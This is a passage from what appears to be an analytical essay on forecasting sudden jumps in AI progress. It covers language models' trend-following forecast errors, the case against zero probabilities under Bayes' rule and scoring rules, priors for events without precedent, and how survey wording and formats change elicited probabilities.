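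**Yes-no scoring hid this failure.** Suppose 100 people turn out to be infected. Two models agree that the total will almost certainly exceed 50, but one puts its 90% point at 200 and the other at 10,000. They score the same on whether infections will exceed 50. The penalty for a 90% point that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first model loses 10 points and the second loses 990. More capable models did better on the game's yes-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. When the researchers took yes-no probabilities from the same distributions, the correlation also changed from −0.51 to +0.50.

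But by one measure, the forecasts' upper tails were usually too low. A model's 90% point should be above the outcome 90% of the time. On average, it was above the outcome only 61% of the time for the quantities prone to decline in the game, and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90%, and they probably scored worse because a few huge overshoots dominated the average. On measles, the average error of the best models was around 400 cases, while for several of the worst it was above 100,000. A forecaster who wanted the right frequency of surprises could reasonably prefer a different model from one who wanted to avoid huge errors.

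Knowing the subject did not reliably help. Warning the models that the trend might not continue did not improve their COVID-19 forecasts. Naming the country and the starting date changed that correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though this may be because the models had information about the pandemic from their training. Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

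Model size and further training to follow instructions both seem to contribute to the errors. In a test of four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the larger models did worse on the simulated epidemics, and so did the versions with the further training. That training made errors at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This test is stronger evidence than the comparison across companies, where capable models also differ in age and design, but it covers only one family of models.

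The breaks in this study were common. Every simulated epidemic turned down, and measles outbreaks always end. In the strategy game, a country's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken. They did not test fast growth that continued, where high upper tails might have been an advantage. The study therefore shows that capable models can underestimate common breaks, but it does not show how they would handle a break that occurs once in a hundred cases.

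Applied to AI, this result gives more reason to worry about missed slowdowns than about missed jumps. A language model given only the growth of effective compute might extend the trend too far and assign too little probability to a shortage of chips or money. That error would raise its probability of fast progress, whereas critics say superforecasters' probabilities are too low. A yes-no question such as METR's would provide little evidence about either error.

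## The mathematical case against assigning zero

Before 2011, Japan's official forecasts in effect assigned zero probability to a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, implies that no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. It also implies that a very small probability can fail almost as badly as zero. The mathematics only partly answers how far above zero a forecaster should go.

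### Why a zero never moves

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a jump in AI, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a jump is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if no jump is coming)

Suppose a laboratory reports a result that is 20 times more likely if a jump is coming than if one is not. A forecaster who started at 10% moves to 69%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9. A forecaster who started at zero stays there, because 20 times zero is zero. The table shows four starting probabilities after one, two and three such results, all independent of each other.

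| Starting probability | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 44% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A probability of zero becomes minus infinity, so a forecaster who starts at zero can never update away from it. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that only infinitely strong evidence could bring someone to zero from any other starting point.

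The resulting advice is to assign a probability of 0 only to what logic can show to be false, and 1 only to what logic can show to be true (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*). The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The forecaster who starts at 0.01% does respond to evidence, but one strong result raises their forecast to only 0.2%. Three such independent results raise it to just under 50%, while someone who started at 1% reaches 80% after two. Signs of a jump in AI would rarely be independent, since several benchmark records may come from the same model, and the jump might happen before three independent signs appeared. A person who started at 0.01% would probably still consider a jump very unlikely when it happened.

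A tiny starting probability does less harm where decisive evidence is available. Lindley accepted a probability of one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, because astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could still change his mind. To do so, the evidence must be about a million times likelier if the moon is cheese than if it isn't. Cheese samples would be strong enough, but AI forecasters rarely get evidence that clear.

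In practice, people who say 0% do sometimes change their minds. The Japanese committee went from no probability to 30%, but only after the disaster, and it had to replace its assumptions. A zero is more dangerous inside a formula, where nobody reconsiders it. In some methods of pooling forecasts, one person's zero overrides everyone else's number.

### What scoring rewards

The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to avoid zeros. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

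p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Nothing the forecaster says can change the first term, so the second is the cost of saying the wrong number. If the true chance is 5%, saying 0% costs 0.05², or 0.0025. Under the log score, the expected cost is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If q is zero and p isn't, the penalty is infinite. The table compares the two rules for an event with a true chance of 5%.

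| Forecast | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.02 |

If an event has a 5% chance of happening, forecasts of 0% and 10% are equally bad in expectation under the Brier score. Under the log score, 10% is a minor error, but 0% has an infinite expected penalty. Even the log score, though, penalizes a forecast for being too low only when the event happens. The 19 times out of 20 that it doesn't, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores slightly better than one who correctly said 5%. When it does happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% loses 3.9 nats more than the other.

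A small error of a given size receives the same Brier penalty at any probability, but its log penalty is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows. Under the log score, the penalty for an error of a tenth of a percentage point is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the Brier rule encourages forecasters to give very small or zero probabilities. The rule gives a better expected score to a forecast of zero than to any forecast more than twice the true chance. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes a similar comparison for rare earthquakes, where a forecast a thousand times too low scores better under the Brier rule than one four times too high. The log score ranks them the other way, with a penalty about 3.7 times as large for the low forecast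 as for the high one.

*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that the American intelligence tournaments in which Tetlock's team identified the superforecasters used the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a participant rounded a correct probability of 1% down to 0% on 100 questions. This would raise their expected total score by 0.01, as much as saying 60% instead of 50% on a single evenly balanced question, which is too little to detect in a tournament score. The tournaments therefore gave superforecasters almost no reason to avoid rounding down, though this doesn't show that they do it.

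The Brier score is a reasonable choice when the difference between 0.1% and 2% wouldn't change anyone's decision. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when whoever wants the forecast needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. That distinction usually matters for questions about a jump in AI, because a 2% chance may justify preparations that a 0.1% chance does not.

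### Whether every possibility deserves some probability

Philosophers call the general form of Cromwell's rule regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines it as a requirement to give every logically consistent proposition a probability above zero. Regularity combined with the ordinary laws of probability is called strict coherence.

In 1955, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended the requirement with an argument about bets. Someone who gives a jump zero probability should consider $0 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a jump happens, so they should be willing to give such tickets away. They could lose money this way but could not gain any. This argument is weaker than the usual betting argument for the laws of probability, in which a person who breaks the laws is certain to lose. The philosopher David Lewis added that someone who assigns zero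 probability to something would stubbornly refuse to believe it whatever the evidence, which is the same point as Cromwell's rule.

The main objections come from cases with infinitely many outcomes. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The line that divides the board in half lies inside a strip covering a thousandth of the board, so the chance that the dart's centre lands on the line is less than one in a thousand. Narrower strips show that the chance is smaller than any ordinary positive number, yet the dart could land there. Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested using infinitesimals, which are positive numbers this small. Mancosu and Massas report that newer theories of infinitesimals have revived this defence. But *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that with enough possibilities, even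 infinitesimals can't give each one a positive probability.

Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects the requirement altogether, arguing that it conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. Easwaran thinks the arguments for it fail. A person can still turn down a bet whose expected value is exactly zero because they could lose but couldn't win. And under some definitions of conditional probability, a person can come to believe something they had assigned zero probability if they learn something else they had assigned zero.

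These objections have little force against Cromwell's rule as advice for forecasters. A question about a jump of ten years or more by 2030 corresponds to a strip of the dartboard, since it covers every jump of at least ten years and every date before the deadline. The probability of a jump of exactly 12.4 years may well be zero, but nobody asks forecasters for it. Easwaran's way of escaping a zero probability doesn't help forecasters either. Evidence about AI, such as benchmark scores and laboratory reports, had a positive probability beforehand, so updating on it can't raise a probability from zero.

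A positive probability doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some starting probabilities satisfy regularity but still never allow a forecaster to generalise from data. For example, a forecaster could give a jump a 10% probability but consider each possible benchmark result just as likely whether or not a jump is coming. They would then stay at 10% until the jump arrived.

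### Kinney's dissent

In *Longtermism and computational complexity*, the philosopher David Kinney disputes the idea that people can simply declare an unprecedented event to have a positive probability. He considers belief networks, which are sets of propositions with probabilities for how each depends on others. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that deciding whether a proposition in such a network has a probability above zero is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do this in a reasonable time for every large network. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a positive probability may therefore be contradicting their other beliefs, with no practical way to find out. Kinney recommends scepticism about such probabilities when the event has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of how it would. He argues that effective altruists should spend less on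 forecasting and more on modelling.

Cooper's result counts just as much against a forecast of zero, because zero is also an answer to the question that is too hard to compute. Kinney replies that not knowing whether a probability is positive doesn't mean we have to treat it as positive. He worries that doing so would justify spending more and more to prevent increasingly unlikely catastrophes. This worry is a reason to be careful about spending, but it doesn't make zero a more accurate forecast.

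The result also concerns the worst case over all possible networks. A forecaster who breaks a jump into three or four conditions can do the calculation by hand. Even for larger networks, Kinney's own figures suggest that estimating probabilities by simulation is practical at the precision most forecasters need. If getting within five percentage points takes a minute, getting within half a point takes 100 minutes, and getting within a hundredth of a point takes about 174 days. Kinney notes that an efficient method for including new evidence works only if nothing in the network has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is the assumption he disputes.

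Kinney's request for a model is reasonable, and a forecaster who can't describe any route to a jump should be less confident in their number. But he is writing about human extinction, which has never happened. Jumps have happened in other technologies, so a forecaster can base a small positive probability of one in AI on those cases.

### How wrong the forecaster's own model might be

Avoiding zero still leaves a choice between 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach this by asking how likely the forecaster's own argument is to contain a mistake. Any calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

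P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of a jump. The forecaster is 90% sure the model is sound, and would put the chance at 10% if it weren't. The combined probability is 0.1% × 90% + 10% × 10%, or 1.09%. This is almost eleven times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model's estimate were exactly zero, the combined probability would still be 1%.

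The answer depends heavily on two numbers that can't come from the model, the forecaster's trust in it and the fallback probability. In the table, the model's estimate stays at 0.1% while the forecaster's trust in it varies. The table also includes a second fallback probability of 1.4%, roughly the chance per decade of a ten-year jump in one measure according to AI Impacts' history of technology.

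| Trust in the model | Result if the fallback is 10% | Result if the fallback is 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1.09% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 0.75% |

Ord and colleagues give some evidence on how often careful arguments fail. A statistical model of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The retraction and error rates are for published science, where other people check the work. A forecaster's informal argument about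 AI is surely wrong more often than one time in 1,000, so 90% confidence in it isn't too low.

A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion. A safety report for the particle accelerator at Brookhaven relied on the fact that high-energy collisions in nature had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would have survived to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier bound of two in a billion. So the fallback probability, meaning the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, needs as much thought as the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call the fallback probability the hardest part to estimate.

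An error in the argument for a 40% forecast may be as likely to make the true probability lower as higher, but a forecast of 0.1% has almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative is higher. The same reasoning pulls down forecasts close to 100%, such as Bloomberg's certainty of an American recession in 2023. A second, independent argument for a low probability reduces the correction, because if each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are.

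The formula also implies that a forecaster who gives an event a 0.5% chance, and is 90% sure of the reasoning behind that forecast, must think the event at most 5% likely if the reasoning fails. That limit is easier to accept for the doubling of world energy consumption in METR's survey than for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, because doubling energy consumption would require new mines and power lines even if the forecaster had misjudged AI.

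### Starting points for events without a precedent

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the probability it gives can never be 0 or 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies it to artificial general intelligence. Researchers had tried for 65 years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 without success, so the rule gives a 1/67, or 1.5%, chance of success in the following year.

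Laplace's rule of succession assumes far too much ignorance. At the Dartmouth conference, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Anyone who counted days instead of years would have given a 50% chance of success on the first day.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors keep the basic method but replace the implausible starting point. The forecaster first chooses a probability f for the first trial, using comparable cases such as ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. In the main version, the chance of success after n failures is then

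1 ÷ (n + 1/f)

A starting value of one in 100 falls to one in 200 after 100 failures. Davidson can slow this fall by giving the starting value more weight. With ten times the weight, the estimate falls only to one in 110. If each calendar year is a trial, a first-year chance of about one in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, which matches his central estimate for that definition of a trial. The chance is 8% if each 1% increase in total research effort is a trial, and 15% if each 1% increase in the largest training run is a trial. His overall estimate was 8%.

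This method ignores how close AI already is to the goal. In 2022, Epoch AI thought this omission made the estimates for the next few years too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. By late 2026, with AI doing a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, the omission more likely makes them too low.

The two methods give very different probabilities of a jump. Suppose again that AI has had no ten-year jump in the 14 years since AlexNet. Laplace's rule gives about a 6% chance of one next year and 40% within a decade. Davidson's formula, starting from AI Impacts' rate of about 0.14% a year, gives 1.4% within a decade, almost the same as if AI had no record. Fourteen years is too little evidence to bring the two estimates together. Nearly all of the difference comes from the starting point, so the forecaster has to defend the choice of comparable cases. The 1.4% estimate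 is easier to defend because AI Impacts derived its rate from the histories of real technologies.

### Objections to small positive numbers

Cromwell's rule applies equally to a jump in AI progress, a sudden ten-year stall, a new law of physics and aliens arriving next year, so it gives no special support to a jump. A forecaster also can't satisfy it by giving everything at least 1%, because 200 mutually exclusive possibilities would then add up to at least 200%. The rule keeps each possibility open to evidence, but the forecaster still has to divide the probability between them using base rates and arguments about how each could happen. Citing Cromwell's rule is therefore not enough to justify a 10% chance of a jump.

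Another worry is that small probabilities of enormous harm could dominate every decision. If any positive probability counts, someone could demand almost unlimited spending by describing a bad enough disaster, just as in Pascal's wager a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs everything else. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

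Both replies seem right, but neither helps with a risk that has a plausible mechanism and a probability of one in a trillion. How much such a risk matters depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 0.008 lives, which would justify doing very little to prevent it. The expected loss becomes overwhelming only if someone also counts a vast number of future lives. People who find that conclusion absurd can limit how much weight they give such stakes. Changing the probability to zero would hide their disagreement about the stakes and leave them unable to respond to evidence.

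Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability can be justified to a sceptic only by past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record. In their view, estimates of human extinction from AI have none of these and are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times the estimates of the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

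They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. But the two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for only one question in 100. A test made up entirely of such rare events would need only a few hundred forecasts, though nobody has that many independent forecasts of AI catastrophes.

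A forecaster who can't decide between 1% and one in a million, and finds them equally plausible, should say about 0.5%, the average of the two. That looks high next to one in a million, but it is the best answer under the log score and also the right probability for placing a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the log score makes matters worse by favoring the high end of an unsure forecaster's range, because it penalizes a mistaken zero without limit and an overestimate hardly at all. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that the average is best.

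Even a perfect reasoner faces a different kind of doubt. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without a catastrophe fits both an optimistic and a pessimistic theory of AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and each side keeps the probability it started with. This is a good explanation of why the XPT's participants hardly changed their forecasts. Theories of takeoff differ more in what they imply for the near future. If AI greatly speeds up research, the pace of research at Anthropic should keep increasing, but if computing power is the limit, it should level off.

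Some organisers of forecasting tournaments share part of this concern. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. But officials still have to make decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares their position with that of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of estimates and would still be worthwhile if the risk were negligible, but they don't propose treating the risk as zero. They particularly oppose using an unexplained number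 to justify restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much less to forecasts of a jump than to forecasts of extinction. They accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build up a record on them. Whether a named measure will move ten years ahead of its trend by a given date is a question of that type. It has an imperfect set of comparable cases, and everyone will eventually learn the answer. A forecaster can give 1% on such a question and explain where the number came from. An estimate of the chance that a jump would lead to a catastrophe is much harder to justify, so a forecast that combines the two should state them separately.

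## How to ask about takeoff speed

Asking members of the public about human extinction in a different way changed their median answer by a factor of 750,000. Answers about takeoff speed probably also depend on how the question is asked, because a jump in AI is another unfamiliar event that many people consider very unlikely. Experiments suggest that some ways of asking work better than others, but most of these experiments were about everyday quantities, and very few tested probabilities of 1% or less.

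### How much wording can matter

The public survey that accompanied the XPT covered 912 college graduates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and of an American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

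The institute switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. People rarely write percentages with several zeros after the decimal point, which may have pushed the first set of answers up. The examples may have pulled the second set down by suggesting that rare events have odds of one in several million. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without).

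The relative size of the two risks barely changed. By the medians, AI accounted for 40% of the extinction risk in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have had a fairly stable view of how the risks compared without a stable estimate of either.

The institute did not try the odds format on the XPT's experts and superforecasters. One staff member, commenting personally, expected it to affect them less, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public's AI forecast, their median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 160,000. The medians below 0.5% in METR's pilot may also depend on the format, by an unknown amount.

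Wording also affected the answers of AI researchers, who know the subject far better than the public does. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and not until 2116 for occupations. Respondents also gave later forecasts when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

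A survey that calculated takeoff speed by subtracting one date from another would have the same errors. If it used the wording about tasks for the start of the takeoff and the wording about occupations for the end, it could report a 69-year takeoff that came entirely from the difference in wording. Asking directly how long the takeoff will last would be safer.

### The LEAP scenarios

LEAP's question about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by 2030 drew two criticisms from Yarrow Bouchard. The first, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), is that even the slowest scenario described extremely fast progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of so much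 progress by 2030 well below 0.1%, and pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose, and the label "slow" may have suggested that this was the least anyone could reasonably expect.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" included anything slower, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Events since then have supported the institute on programming, but not on household robots. In early 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR's test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. When a scenario bundles several predictions and only some come true, people who agree about the facts can disagree about which scenario fits.

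The same bundling makes the question nearly useless for studying jumps, because a panelist who expected steady, very fast progress and one who expected a sudden jump in 2029 would both choose "rapid".

The second criticism concerned what the answers meant. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two can be. In an example close to titotal's, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then

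0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The same calculation can also infer an expert's probability from their answer. An expert who had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a chance of less than 5%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored the squared error, so the first expert's best answer was the average, 35%. If LEAP had scored the absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share in the likelier case.

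Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering. The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes.

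Some evidence supports that defence. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasters who predicted each other's predictions were often as accurate as those who predicted events directly. Asking what colleagues will say may also help people who are reluctant to state their own view, such as academics who fear ridicule. But readers can't tell from a single number whether a panelist doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts that the panel would recognise it. titotal proposes asking first for the panelist's own probability, then for the panel's most common answer, and then for the share who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The extra questions are worthwhile because most readers want the answer to the first, and researchers can score the others.

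### Asking for values instead of probabilities

A survey can fix some values and ask how likely each is, or fix some probabilities and ask which values go with them. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, tested both formats on 1,147 people over a series of surveys, using questions about the exchange rate between the dollar and the Russian rouble. The first format asked for the chance that the rate would be below 80, between 80 and 85, and so on. The second asked for quantiles, such as the value that the rate had a 5% chance of being at or below.

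| Measure | Probabilities of fixed values | Values at fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy that a person's accuracy in other surveys explained | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency across six questions (1 = perfect) | 0.06–0.56 | 0.54–0.76 |

Quantile questions were clearly better at identifying good forecasters. Scores in the other format depended more on luck. In the researchers' simulations, when something unexpected happened, only poor forecasters who had given it an extreme probability could get a perfect score.

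The results don't show that people forecast more accurately when they answer in quantiles. The two formats used different scoring rules, which may account for part of the gap. Some participants misunderstood the quantile questions and gave lower values for higher percentages. The outermost quantiles were 5% and 95%, so the experiment provides little evidence about probabilities of 1%.

Quantiles still have an advantage for questions about jumps. A forecaster who is asked for the chance of a ten-year jump can write 0% without much thought. A forecaster who is asked how many years ahead of trend an advance would have to be to have only a 1% chance must think about the tail. The survey's organisers also don't have to choose a threshold that might hint at what they consider plausible. Karger and colleagues proposed this method for existential risks, in which forecasters would name the outcomes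 they considered 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1% likely, but reported no test of it.

Either format is better than asking only for a best guess. According to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey that collected one number per person would miss that uncertainty.

### Ranges and bins

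Some protocols have experts give the ends of a range before their best guess, in the hope that they will consider extreme outcomes before settling on a central one. One is IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts answer alone, compare their reasoning, and revise their answers, which a facilitator then combines. In the usual four-step IDEA question, experts give the lowest realistic value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth.

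*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested the four-step question in three studies, each with 21 to 34 specialists in public health or ecology. Ranges that should have contained the answer 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues consider a large improvement on the results of earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step question reduced overconfidence more than a three-step version in which the researchers set the confidence level, but the samples were so small that the true benefit could be anything from negligible to large.

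The order of the steps may matter less than IDEA's designers hoped. Three later experiments, with 550 participants in the final analysis, varied whether the range or the best guess came first. The order had no detectable effect on how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the answer. Ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time did so 62% to 67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when the range came first. The four-step question probably helps mostly because experts can say how confident they are, instead of producing a range for a confidence level someone else chose.

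When experts choose their own confidence levels, researchers usually make the answers comparable by stretching each range in proportion to the confidence level, which can understate the tail. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the largest advance will be one year ahead of trend, with a range of zero to three years at 60% confidence. Stretching that range to 99% confidence moves the upper end to 4.3 years. If the forecaster's uncertainty above the best guess follows a normal curve, the upper end should be about 7.1 years, and a fat tail would put it higher still. Proportional stretching is a reasonable approximation from 60% to 80%, but further out it can suggest that a forecaster considers a distant jump almost impossible when they never said so. A survey about jumps should therefore ask about the tail separately.

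Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tried a different remedy, dividing the whole range of outcomes into bins and asking people for the probability of each. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* presents this as a simple way to stop people from being too precise. In the experiments, 90% ranges calculated from the bins were wider than the ranges people gave directly, and contained the right answer more often. The obvious explanation seemed to be that having to consider every possible outcome makes people notice some they would otherwise ignore.

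Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bins themselves had widened the ranges, because a person who sees eight empty bins may feel obliged to put something in each, even those they consider impossible. They therefore ran ten experiments that measured confidence in the same way whether or not people had filled in bins. In one experiment, football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in eight bins, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. Everyone then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet on their prediction that could pay 40 cents.

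Filling in bins usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. They think putting most of the probability around a first guess reinforces belief in it.

The method still has some value despite these results, because a survey's users care more about the recorded probabilities than about how sure people feel, and the ranges from bins did contain the answer more often. In the far tail, though, forecasters who feel that every bin needs a number could make large errors. A forecaster who thinks a ten-year jump has a 0.1% chance would overstate it tenfold by putting a token 1% in the top bin. Splitting that bin in two might double the error. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with their diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start.

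Full distributions can also be too narrow. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* reports three experiments in which people judged roughly how much a quantity varied but did not allow enough for their own ignorance. A forecaster could make the same mistake by considering how erratic AI records have been without adding any doubt about whether the trend will continue. One way to elicit that doubt directly is to ask how likely the trend line is to be a poor guide.

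### Conditions and comparisons

Conditional questions ask forecasters to suppose that something has happened and then give a probability. They can reveal why people disagree, as they did in METR's pilot. Karger and colleagues suggest organising such questions as a tree, with early events on the first branches and the final outcome at the tips. They judge each branching event, A, by an evidence ratio:

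|average forecast if A − average forecast if not A| ÷ average spread of forecasts within each branch

In their illustration, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it does not. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of ten percentage points in both cases, the ratio of the difference between the two chances to the standard deviation would be 3.5. If the first question is instead whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the chance of rapid growth is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

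The XPT shows why such a test might be useful. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about existential risk, so learning the answers to those questions couldn't show which group was right. A good condition must also have a reasonable chance of happening. Karger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would be very informative about the risk of extinction but is too unlikely to be of much use as a warning sign. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but less informative.

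Probability trees are meant to help with small probabilities by replacing one tiny number with several larger ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether they make forecasts of rare events more accurate. A long tree could make forecasts worse if people treat related conditions as independent, as the rating agencies came close to doing with mortgage defaults.

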